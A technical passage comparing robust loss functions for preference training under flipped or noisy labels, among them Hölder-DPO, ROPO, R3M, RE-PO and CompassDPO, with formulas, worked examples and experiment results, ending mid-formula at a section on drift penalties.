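Jonathan Barron, a computer-vision researcher, published a formula in 2019 that joins many of these losses into one family. With a scale of 1, the pull is

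u · (1 + u²/|α−2|)^(α/2 − 1),

where the developer chooses α. For large u, the pull behaves like u^(α−1). It therefore grows without limit if α is above 1, levels off at α = 1 and redescends below that. The squared loss is the limit as α approaches 2. At α = 1 the pull is u/√(1 + u²), which is the transform that Li and colleagues used to bound the distances in GRPO. At α = 0 the pull is that of the Cauchy loss with a scale of √2. At α = −2 a residual of 10 has a pull of only 0.015.

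A developer can also fit α to the data, but the loss then has to include the constant that makes the matching probability density integrate to one. Without that constant, training could lower the loss simply by reducing α, which shrinks the penalty on large residuals. The constant exists only for α of 0 or more, so the fitted tails can't be heavier than the Cauchy distribution's.

### DPO losses that allow for flips

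In a comparison, the margin m replaces the residual. Like the pull of the Huber loss, DPO's weight σ(−m) is bounded but not redescending, so flipped labels can still do harm. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) swapped the labels of 10% or 30% of the pairs in a dataset, and DPO's performance dropped significantly. Lowering β, the penalty for drift, didn't restore performance to the level reached with clean labels.

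The simplest remedies assume that each label is wrong with a fixed probability ε. Write L(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of using ε:

conservative DPO: (1−ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)
robust DPO: [(1−ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1−2ε).

Conservative DPO, which they credit to Mitchell (2023), trains on both possible labels in proportion to their probabilities. Robust DPO is their own method, and it subtracts the part of the loss that flips would contribute on average. The formulas differ mainly in one sign, and their weights move in opposite directions:

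conservative weight = σ(−m) − ε
robust weight = σ(−m) + ε/(1−2ε).

Robust DPO gives every pair more weight, including the flipped ones. This works because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the extra weight favours the correct side overall. Suppose the correct margin is 3, 10% of the labels are flipped, and the dataset has many labels for each kind of pair. DPO then settles at a margin of 1.83, conservative DPO at 1.32, and robust DPO at 3.

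With one label per pair and a flexible model, conservative DPO has the advantage over robust DPO. At ε = 10%, its weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and training pushes any larger margin back down, which prevents the runaway confidence described earlier for DPO. Robust DPO makes that problem worse, because at the same ε its weight never falls below 0.125 and its loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

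Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between robust DPO's policy and the best one shrinks like

1/(1−2ε) · √(d/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of parameters. By this bound, flips at a rate of 10% raise the amount of data needed by a factor of 1.6, and flips at a rate of 40% by a factor of 25. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, and it requires the original model's responses to cover those features well.

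The proof also assumes that ε is known and the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. But a single rate can't describe heavy-tailed latent noise, which flips labels much more often on close pairs. With Cauchy noise of scale 1, annotators choose the better response in 96.8% of pairs with a gap of 10. If a developer sets ε to 5%, the correction turns this into a probability of (0.968 − 0.05)/0.9, or 102%. No finite margin matches a probability above 100%, so training keeps raising the margin.

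Dr. DPO, the method proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, doesn't need a flip rate. Its loss is

−β′ · log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ),

where β′ is a positive setting, and the weight on a pair is

σ(−m) · σ(m)^(1/β′) / ( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ).

As β′ grows, the loss approaches ordinary DPO. For smaller β′, it gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This is equivalent to shifting weight during training towards the pairs that already fit best, with a KL penalty for departing from equal weights. The loss therefore assumes that a pair with a high loss is probably mislabelled.

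### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use the influence function to calculate how far adding a small share of flipped pairs to a clean dataset would move the best parameters under each of these losses. The shift is proportional to the gradient of the loss on the flipped pairs, and each pair's gradient is its weight times the gradient of its margin. They call a loss redescending if this influence vanishes as the probability the model assigns to the flipped label approaches zero.

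DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO fail this test because their weights approach 1, 1 − ε and (1−ε)/(1−2ε), respectively, instead of zero. Dr. DPO appears to be redescending by Fujisawa and colleagues' definition, although they say it is not. Their proof takes the average in the denominator over flipped pairs only, but in the gradient that average runs over the whole dataset. A single flipped pair hardly changes it, so the pair's weight falls to zero. However, Dr. DPO behaves like ordinary DPO in a batch where every pair has the same margin.

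Their own method, Hölder-DPO, starts from the fact that DPO minimises the KL divergence between the observed labels and the model's predictions. KL divergence is sensitive to outliers, because −log σ(m) grows without limit as the predicted probability of the label approaches zero. They replace it with the density power divergence, one of a family called Hölder divergences in robust statistics. The loss for one pair becomes

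−(1+γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1+γ),

where γ is positive. The case γ = 1 is the easiest to understand, because the loss is then (1 − σ(m))² − 1. Apart from the constant, this is the squared error of the predicted probability. That error is 0.987 at a margin of −5 and can never exceed 1, so making a bad prediction even worse adds almost nothing to the loss.

Changing the divergence multiplies DPO's weight in the influence function by σ(m)^γ. The table compares the results for ε = 10%, γ = 1 and β′ = 1, with the average in Dr. DPO's denominator set to 0.8.

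| Loss | Margin 5 | Margin 0 | Margin −5 | Margin −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.093 | 0.4 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Robust DPO | 0.132 | 0.625 | 1.118 | 1.125 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.008 | 0.31 | 0.008 | 0.00006 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.00005 |

The loss the software minimises has a slightly different weight, γ(1+γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)². The extra factor of σ(−m) appears because Fujisawa and colleagues approximate an integral by an average over the training pairs. This factor is close to 1 for badly misranked pairs, so the weight still falls back toward zero as the misranking gets worse.

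At γ = 2, the value in most of their experiments, the practical loss has another useful property. The losses for a label and for its reverse always add up to −1. If flips occur at random with rate ε, the average loss is therefore

(1−2ε) · (loss on the clean labels) − ε,

which has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss. The developer doesn't need to know ε, as long as it is below one half. However, the useful part of the loss shrinks as flips become more common, and at a rate of 40% only a fifth of it remains.

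The drawback of this property is that the model learns which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is. If 94% of annotators prefer response A to response B, DPO's best margin is about 2.7. With γ = 2, the best margin is infinite for any majority that prefers A, whether it is 94% or 51%.

### Correct but surprising labels

Hölder-DPO's weight depends only on the margin, so a correct label that contradicts the model loses as much weight as a flipped one. Suppose a model favours a confident medical answer by a margin of 5, and an expert correctly marks that answer as worse because it contains a dangerous dosage. DPO gives the expert's label a weight of 0.993, while Hölder-DPO with γ = 1 gives it 0.0066, about 150 times less.

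In DPO, the trained model usually starts as a copy of the original, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight. A label becomes surprising only after the model has learned from other pairs to predict a different one. The risk is therefore greatest for a correct label that contradicts many similar ones. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion as the target and deviations from it as noise, which they consider inappropriate for applications such as deliberative dialogue.

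The model's starting point also matters. Suppose a developer trains a model with DPO until it has memorised some flipped labels, and then switches to Hölder-DPO. The flipped labels have positive margins, and any correct labels that contradict them have very negative ones. The new loss would give those correct labels almost no weight, so the model would keep the errors.

β plays the part of the scale here, because it multiplies the log-ratios in the margin. A log-ratio difference of −50 gives a margin of −5 at β = 0.1, and Hölder-DPO almost ignores the pair. At β = 0.01 the margin is only −0.5, and with γ = 1 the weight is 0.235, close to its maximum.

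### Are flipped pairs really unlikely?

To estimate how many labels are wrong, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the true model would give flipped labels almost no probability. More exactly, they assume that σ(m)^γ, where m is the true model's margin, averages close to zero over the flipped pairs.

This is reasonable for clerical errors on easy pairs. If the true margin is 5, the reversed label has a probability of 0.7%. But errors of judgement happen mostly on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a true margin of 1 and the other half a true margin of 5. Under logistic noise, about 98% of the flips occur on the close pairs, where the reversed label has a probability of 27%. Cauchy noise produces more flips on the easy pairs, but about 80% of all flips still occur on the close ones.

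The estimate of the flip rate shows what can go wrong. The method calculates the share of clean labels as

(average of σ(m)) · (sum of σ(m)^γ) / (sum of σ(m)^(1+γ)).

The formula is exact if the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. But its result is below 1 whenever the probabilities vary between pairs, even if no label is flipped. Suppose half the recorded labels have a probability of 99% and the other half, on harder pairs, have 60%. With γ = 2, the formula gives an estimate of about 10% wrong labels. The method would then remove the tenth of the dataset with the lowest probabilities, all from the harder pairs.

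### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT2-large complete the openings of IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the completions, and the scores determined the correct preferences. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO achieved a higher average reward than DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose.

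With 40% of the labels flipped, the results depended on γ as follows. The last column follows from the two before it.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flips | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

With the default γ = 2, nearly all the labels the method flagged were wrong, but it missed almost half of the 4,000 flipped labels. Setting γ = 6 worked better, though a developer would have to know the true flip rate to tell that it was the best choice. Fujisawa and colleagues found that the default estimated the flip rate accurately up to a true rate of about 20%, after which its estimates levelled off.

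A second test used Golden HH, a version of the HH-RLHF dialogue data in which GPT-4 had rewritten low-quality preferred responses. Hölder-DPO again had the highest win rate, with both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and it identified the flipped labels almost perfectly.

The team also trained two larger models on multilingual conversations from the OASST1 dataset, again with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

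| Loss | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The two losses that reduce the weight of surprising pairs performed best. Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO here, although Chowdhury and colleagues found it more robust than DPO and conservative DPO on film reviews and HH-RLHF.

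These tests favour Hölder-DPO in one respect. The experimenters flipped labels at random, regardless of how close the pair was. The film-review test also left out the closest pairs, and Golden HH probably has many easy pairs, since GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred responses. The results show that the loss copes well with clerical errors, but they provide little evidence about flips caused by heavy-tailed judgement errors, which are concentrated on close pairs.

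The cleaning experiment used the original HH-RLHF labels, and Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of them were wrong. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs and retrained, every method's win rate improved, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. They explain that simpler methods can align a model more effectively once the flipped labels are gone, so they also recommend using Hölder-DPO to filter data before ordinary training.

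But some of the labels it removed may have been right. In one flagged pair, a user asks how to snort cocaine, and both responses offer to help. The annotator preferred the slightly less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flip because the other response was more helpful, but the label would be correct if the annotator was judging harmlessness.

### What robustness costs when the labels are good

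Kim, Verma and colleagues (*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025) measured the downside of robustness more directly. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the share of annotators who would prefer the first response. A developer can get q by averaging several votes or querying an automated judge repeatedly. The method assumes the true share could differ from q by as much as √(ρ·q(1−q)), where ρ sets the degree of caution, and trains on whichever value in that range gives the highest loss.

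DPO-PRO does the opposite of Dr. DPO, which shifts weight towards the pairs with the lowest loss. Its loss is the DPO loss plus a penalty proportional to the size of the margin, and the penalty is largest when opinion is evenly divided. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the margin that minimises the loss is 0.72, compared with 1.39 under DPO. At the same ρ, if q is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero, so the model learns no preference from the pair. If a pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. DPO-PRO therefore limits overconfidence on uncertain pairs but gives no protection when a pair's only label is flipped.

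Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback with each preference share moved towards its opposite, as if annotators had flipped 30% or 60% of their choices. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as scored by a reward model.

| Loss | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
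| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

On clean labels, a little caution improved on DPO by this measure, while the most cautious setting lowered the score by 2.6 percentage points. When a language model judged the responses instead, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat every version of DPO-PRO on clean labels. With 30% of labels flipped, both beat every version of DPO-PRO by either measure, though one version came close to DPO under reward-model scoring.

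The most cautious version did best at 60% flips because its loss encouraged learning from the misleading labels the least. At that rate, the labels favor the wrong response on average, and every preference share falls between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, the best margin is then zero for every pair.

The largest drop in performance from using a robust loss appeared in a specialised task. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal-health programme that must choose which women receive a limited number of phone calls. An automated judge compared the resulting call schedules with those in the training data. Without flipped labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, the order reversed, with DPO-PRO winning 63.9%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%.

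These figures suggest that robustness can reduce performance when the labels are good, but the exact size of the loss is doubtful. Flipping labels raised DPO-PRO's win rate by almost 29 points, even though wrong labels add no information about which schedules are better. The flips may have changed how strongly the penalty acted, or the evaluation may have been noisy, since the training set covered only 190 prompts.

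## Can bad feedback be filtered out without losing hard but correct examples?

A robust loss reduces the influence of a suspicious label, while a filter removes or reverses the label, as Hölder-DPO's mislabel detection does. A filter therefore needs a way to tell which labels are wrong. The usual sign is a high loss, which means the label contradicts the model's prediction.

Suppose the model favours the rejected response by a margin of 3 in three comparisons. In the first, the annotator clicked the wrong button. In the second, an expert noticed a dangerous dosage that the model hasn't learned to recognise. In the third, the annotator prefers short answers, though most prefer long ones. The DPO loss is 3.05 in all three cases, so the loss alone can't separate an error from a hard example or a minority view.

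When a label contradicts the model's ranking, the probability that the label is wrong depends on the model's accuracy as well as the annotators'. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, the model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. Then wrong labels that contradict the model make up 9% of the data, and correct labels that contradict it make up another 9%, so discarding every contradiction would remove equal numbers of each. If the model ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, about 31% of the contradictions are labelling errors.

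### Capping the pull of a suspicious label

R3M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, keeps every comparison but gives each one its own outlier term δ, which stands for the annotator's error. With m as the margin, training minimises the average of

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

over the model's parameters and all the outlier terms. A large δ explains a surprising label without any change to the model. The absolute-value penalty, known as an ℓ1 penalty, can keep δ at exactly zero for most pairs.

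Training alternates between two steps. With the model held fixed, the best outlier term for a pair is

δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 ).

The model then takes an ordinary gradient step with δ held fixed. Substituting the formula into the gradient shows that each pair's weight is the smaller of λ and DPO's usual weight σ(−m). At λ = 0.9, only pairs with a margin below −2.2 get an outlier term and a weight of 0.9. At λ = 0.1, every pair with a margin below 2.2 has a weight of 0.1. R3M therefore caps the influence of a surprising label but never reduces it towards zero, and it treats the expert's label like the misclick.

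Bukharin and colleagues prove an error bound for a finite set of prompts and responses. With s outliers among n comparisons, the squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times

(s + number of prompt-response combinations)/n.

The error therefore vanishes only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the sample. Going from 100 outliers in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million would fit this condition, but a constant 10% would not.

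The theorem gives only limited support for R3M. Its constant grows exponentially with the size of the largest outlier term, which the proof assumes is bounded, so the theorem doesn't suit heavy-tailed latent errors. The proof also sets λ to 1 in the units used here, which makes every δ zero, so the bound applies equally to an ordinary fit without outlier terms.

The evidence for R3M comes from experiments in which Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on comparisons with three kinds of error: logistic noise, a short-sighted annotator who gives more weight to recent events, and an "irrational" annotator who gets the clearest pairs wrong. R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings. The table shows results for the irrational annotator, with the ordinary loss first and R3M second. Each score is a share of the score achieved by training on the true reward.

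| Labels flipped | Half-cheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

When annotators mislabelled the clearest quarter of the pairs, R3M still did better than the other method, but both mostly failed. Cauchy noise also flips labels on clear pairs, but only on a few per cent of them.

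The team also trained Llama-2 7B on the original human labels of HH-RLHF and TL;DR. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the responses after this training with those from the model before preference training.

| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| DPO, then filtering and retraining | 55.1% | 62.6% |

With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so chance could explain part of R3M's gains. R3M also scored higher than DPO when Bukharin and colleagues flipped extra labels at random. It assigned outlier terms to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These percentages depend on λ, so they aren't direct estimates of the error rate. Claude 3 agreed with the labels less often on the pairs with outlier terms than on the rest.

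The last row of the table shows a simple filter that kept only pairs whose margin under a first DPO model exceeded a threshold. It worked as well as R3M on summaries but did worse than no filtering on dialogue, where it may have removed too many useful comparisons.

### Discarding the highest losses

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, build the filter into training. Each of the N comparisons gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

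(1/N) · Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = (1 − ρ)N,

where ρ is the share to discard. Without the constraint, setting every weight to zero would be the best solution. With it, the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest. ROPO therefore alternates between training the model and discarding the share ρ with the highest losses, usually 20%.

Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss is a poor way to identify wrong labels. Suppose annotators would prefer the better response 60% of the time, and random errors then flip 30% of the labels. DPO's best prediction would give a correct label a probability of 54% and a wrong one 46%. If the model's prediction is off by more than 4 points, the wrong label can get the higher probability and therefore the lower loss.

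ROPO therefore adds α · σ(−m) to the DPO loss and rescales the sum. With α = 14, the setting in the main experiments, a pair's weight is about 1 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at −5 and never below 0.25 at more negative margins. Like Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, the added term has the same minimum with or without random label flips and exaggerates majority preferences. If annotators split 60 to 40, the combined loss is lowest at a margin of 2.0, which corresponds to a predicted split of 88 to 12. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities.

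For a given model, ROPO's loss and DPO's loss rank pairs in the same order, because both fall as the margin rises. Filtering by either loss would therefore discard the same pairs, and any improvement has to come from the model that ROPO's loss trains. In a test on TL;DR with random flips, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. Even ROPO's filter would discard two unflipped labels for every three flipped ones.

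ROPO keeps the prompts from discarded pairs by generating three new responses to each. It pairs each new response with each of the two originals, assumes that the original is better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which a filter might remove because of one wrong label. However, the new pair's label is a guess, and choosing the lowest loss favours pairs in which the model already prefers the original response.

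ROPO was tested with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison and TL;DR, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and ROPO had a higher win rate than DPO, IPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO in every setting. For Mistral on TL;DR, DPO's win rate fell from 63.0% to 49.6% as the flip rate rose to 40%, while ROPO's fell from 79.0% to 75.8%.

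ROPO benefited from longer training, but with 20% of the preference labels flipped, it already scored 68.8% after one pass through the data, compared with DPO's 56.8%.

A breakdown for Mistral on UltraFeedback shows how much came from filtering.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| New loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| New loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
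| New loss, filter and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

When 40% of the preference labels were flipped, the new loss added 3.7 points and the filter added 1.7. Filtering hardly changed the result when no labels were deliberately flipped. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out a fixed share of examples, ρ, can remove too much or too little, because developers don't know the true error rate.

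### Estimating whether each label is right

Knowing who gave a label can help to separate an expert's correction from a careless error. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is correct. If the model assigns a probability of p = σ(m) to a label, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1−p)(1−η)).

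RE-PO trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w. It then moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model.

The pair's net pull towards the recorded label is w − p. The table shows how it varies with reliability.

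| | Margin 5 | Margin 0 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| RE-PO, reliability 99% | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| RE-PO, reliability 90% | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| RE-PO, reliability 60% | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

A surprising label from a 99% reliable expert affects the update about eight times as strongly as one from a 90% reliable annotator. When an annotator's reliability η is above one half, a low w only shrinks the label's net effect towards zero, although Cao and colleagues describe it as reversing the update. When η is below one half, the update does reverse, and training treats the annotator's labels as evidence for the opposite preference. This could happen to a careful annotator whose tastes differ from the majority's.

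Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's preference probabilities are already correct, but those probabilities are what the model is being trained to learn. The formula also assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every pair, so someone who is excellent on medicine but weak on programming gets a single average reliability estimate.

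The main experiments added no artificial noise. They used comparisons derived from UltraFeedback, which don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SimPO and CPO are other losses related to DPO.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
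|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

For comparison, Hölder-DPO reached 30.1% with Mistral and 39.3% with Llama. RE-PO improved the score for every loss in the table, but its largest gain, 7 points for DPO with Mistral, depended on the starting value for reliability. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 lowered the score from 35.5% to about 31%. The main experiments used the highest-scoring setting, so the 7-point gain is probably an overestimate.

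A test on MultiPref, which has 227 identified human annotators, comes closer to real annotation errors. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. It assigned high reliability to most annotators and much less weight to a minority. The test compared RE-PO with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't separate the benefit of knowing who gave each label from the benefit of reweighting.

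### Reversing labels and capping losses within a batch

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, combine a correction for strongly inconsistent labels with a limit on high losses. The correction compares the loss on the recorded label with the loss on its reverse. The difference is exactly −m, so only pairs with negative margins qualify. A weight w, which is zero for most pairs, mixes the two losses:

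(1 − w) · loss on the label + w · loss on the reversed label.

The average w in a batch can't exceed 0.3. When w reaches 1 for a pair, its label is fully reversed. If that pair has a margin of −5, the net pull towards the recorded label is only −0.007, because the model already ranks the other response higher. Reversing the label therefore mainly removes its influence.

The second step caps the highest 30% of losses in the batch by moving them towards a threshold. This is a soft form of winsorising, which replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit. The cap is stronger for losses further above the threshold, so it is gentle for moderately difficult pairs. With 32 pairs and an average cap strength of 0.25, any pair that accounts for more than an eighth of the total excess over the threshold has its loss replaced entirely by the threshold, which removes that pair's influence on training.

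Liu and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. They also flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, but only for the smallest model, Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4.1 mini compared the safety of Pythia's responses with that of the dataset's preferred responses, and a separate classifier counted unsafe responses.

| Loss | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no added flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
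|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

Dr. DPO achieved most of CompassDPO's improvement over DPO without a separate correction step. Across the four models, CompassDPO's win rate was 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than Dr. DPO's when no label flips were added. When Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, capping the losses helped more than reversing labels.

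When a filter that removed the selected high losses replaced the soft cap, Llama-3.2-3B improved slightly on some safety measures, but it scored lower on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. Those high-loss pairs evidently held useful information, as the poor result of plain filtering on dialogue also suggests.

### Errors that depend on the content

None of these experiments drew label errors from Cauchy or Student-t latent noise. Most of the added errors were random flips, whereas latent noise mainly flips labels on close pairs. If the model's margin on such a pair is 0.2, a wrong label has a loss of 0.80, only slightly above the 0.60 of a correct one. A filter that removes the highest-loss examples first would remove a correct label with a margin of −2, whose loss is 2.13, before either of these.

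Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME, a filter developed for random label flips, on errors that depend on the pair's content. RIME keeps labels with a low KL divergence from the reward model's prediction and reverses those with the highest divergence. For a label of exactly one or zero, this divergence equals the comparison loss.

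A program labeled which of two simulated robot movements had the higher true reward, and the researchers then flipped between 10% and 40% of its labels. The table shows the total reward that robots trained with RIME earned when 30% of the labels were flipped, averaged over five runs.

| Pairs with flipped labels | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
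| Reward model least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Both similar and uncertain | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Flipping the labels on which the reward model was least certain cut the half-cheetah's reward by more than 60% compared with random flips. At a flip rate of 40%, the half-cheetah learned almost nothing, scoring 2 instead of 309. But on the walker, these flips did less harm than random ones. Standard deviations between runs ranged from 83 to 228, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

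RIME also often did worse than methods with no filter. It fell short of the best of four methods in 94% of cases on the half-cheetah task, 63% on the walker and 56% on the quadruped.

Errors on the pairs the reward model is least certain about are an especially hard test because the affected pairs change as the model changes. Real annotators don't know which pairs these are. Errors in comparing two similar movements are closer to ordinary human mistakes. They can be hard to detect, but each may do little damage because the movements deserve similar rewards.

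The share of labels that are wrong is, by itself, a poor guide to how much damage the errors will do. In one test, a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, acted as an automated judge, comparing images of a cart balancing a pole. It got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, mostly on similar images. The system trained on its labels still scored −201, while one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate scored −2,237 (higher is better).

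### When a model filters its own data

A filter based on the model's own loss can reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 annotators compare a confident medical answer containing a dangerous dosage with a safer answer, and 60 miss the dosage and prefer the dangerous one. DPO settles at a margin of 0.41 in favour of the dangerous answer. The 40 correct labels then have a loss of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the wrong ones. If the developer removes the 20 labels with the highest loss, they will all be correct ones, and retraining raises the wrong margin to 1.10. Another round removes the other 20 correct labels, leaving only wrong ones.

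ROPO's limit on discards applies to the whole dataset, so it doesn't protect a small group of prompts. Suppose comparisons from such a group make up 5% of the data and 40% of their labels are correct. Those correct labels are 2% of the dataset, so a filter that discards 20% could remove them all.

The model can also memorise an error before filtering begins. Liang and colleagues found that under DPO the losses on flipped and correct labels moved closer together as training continued. Filtering too early is also risky, because the margins are not yet very informative. CompassDPO waits until 30% of training is complete before reversing labels, and without any delay it could do worse than ordinary DPO.

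Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if the starting model's preferences are badly wrong, because the model would then assign high confidence to incorrect labels. In the robot tests, SURF, which adds labels generated by its own reward model, often performed worst. Li and colleagues suggest that SURF amplified the annotators' errors.

Scoring each prompt with a model that hasn't trained on it, as Khorasani and colleagues do, would reduce memorisation. It wouldn't solve the dosage problem, because the other training data probably contain the same mistake.

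### What repeated annotation adds

Collecting more labels on the same pair provides evidence independent of the model. If one annotator clicked the wrong button, the others will usually disagree with that label. If the pair is close, the votes will be nearly even. If the label reflects a minority view, the same people will disagree with the majority on the same kinds of prompts.

If annotators err independently 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. On a hard pair where each annotator errs 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35.2% of the time with three votes and 31.7% with five. The share of votes is still useful on hard pairs, because the developer can use it to avoid training the model towards a large margin.

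A developer can save money by using the filter to decide which pairs to relabel. Suppose it flags 20,000 of 100,000 comparisons, and 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, as in the ROPO test. Discarding them would remove 12,000 errors and 8,000 correct labels. If two new annotators judge each flagged pair instead, and the developer reverses a label only when both disagree with it, the results depend on how difficult the pairs are:

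| Error rate of the new annotators | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,680 | 320 |
| 40% | 4,320 | 1,280 |

This takes 40,000 new judgements, compared with 200,000 for relabelling the whole dataset. The calculation assumes that the new annotators make independent mistakes. If most of them would also miss the dangerous dosage, more votes would not correct the error, and the developer would need a medical expert's judgement.

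## Does a penalty for drifting from the original model protect against extreme reward errors?

Even after careful relabelling, a trained reward model will overrate some responses. Unlike random noise, these errors recur every time the reward model scores the same response. Training therefore reinforces an overrated response whenever the model being trained writes it, which makes that model write it more often.

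Developers usually try to contain these errors by penalising drift. Reinforcement learning then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

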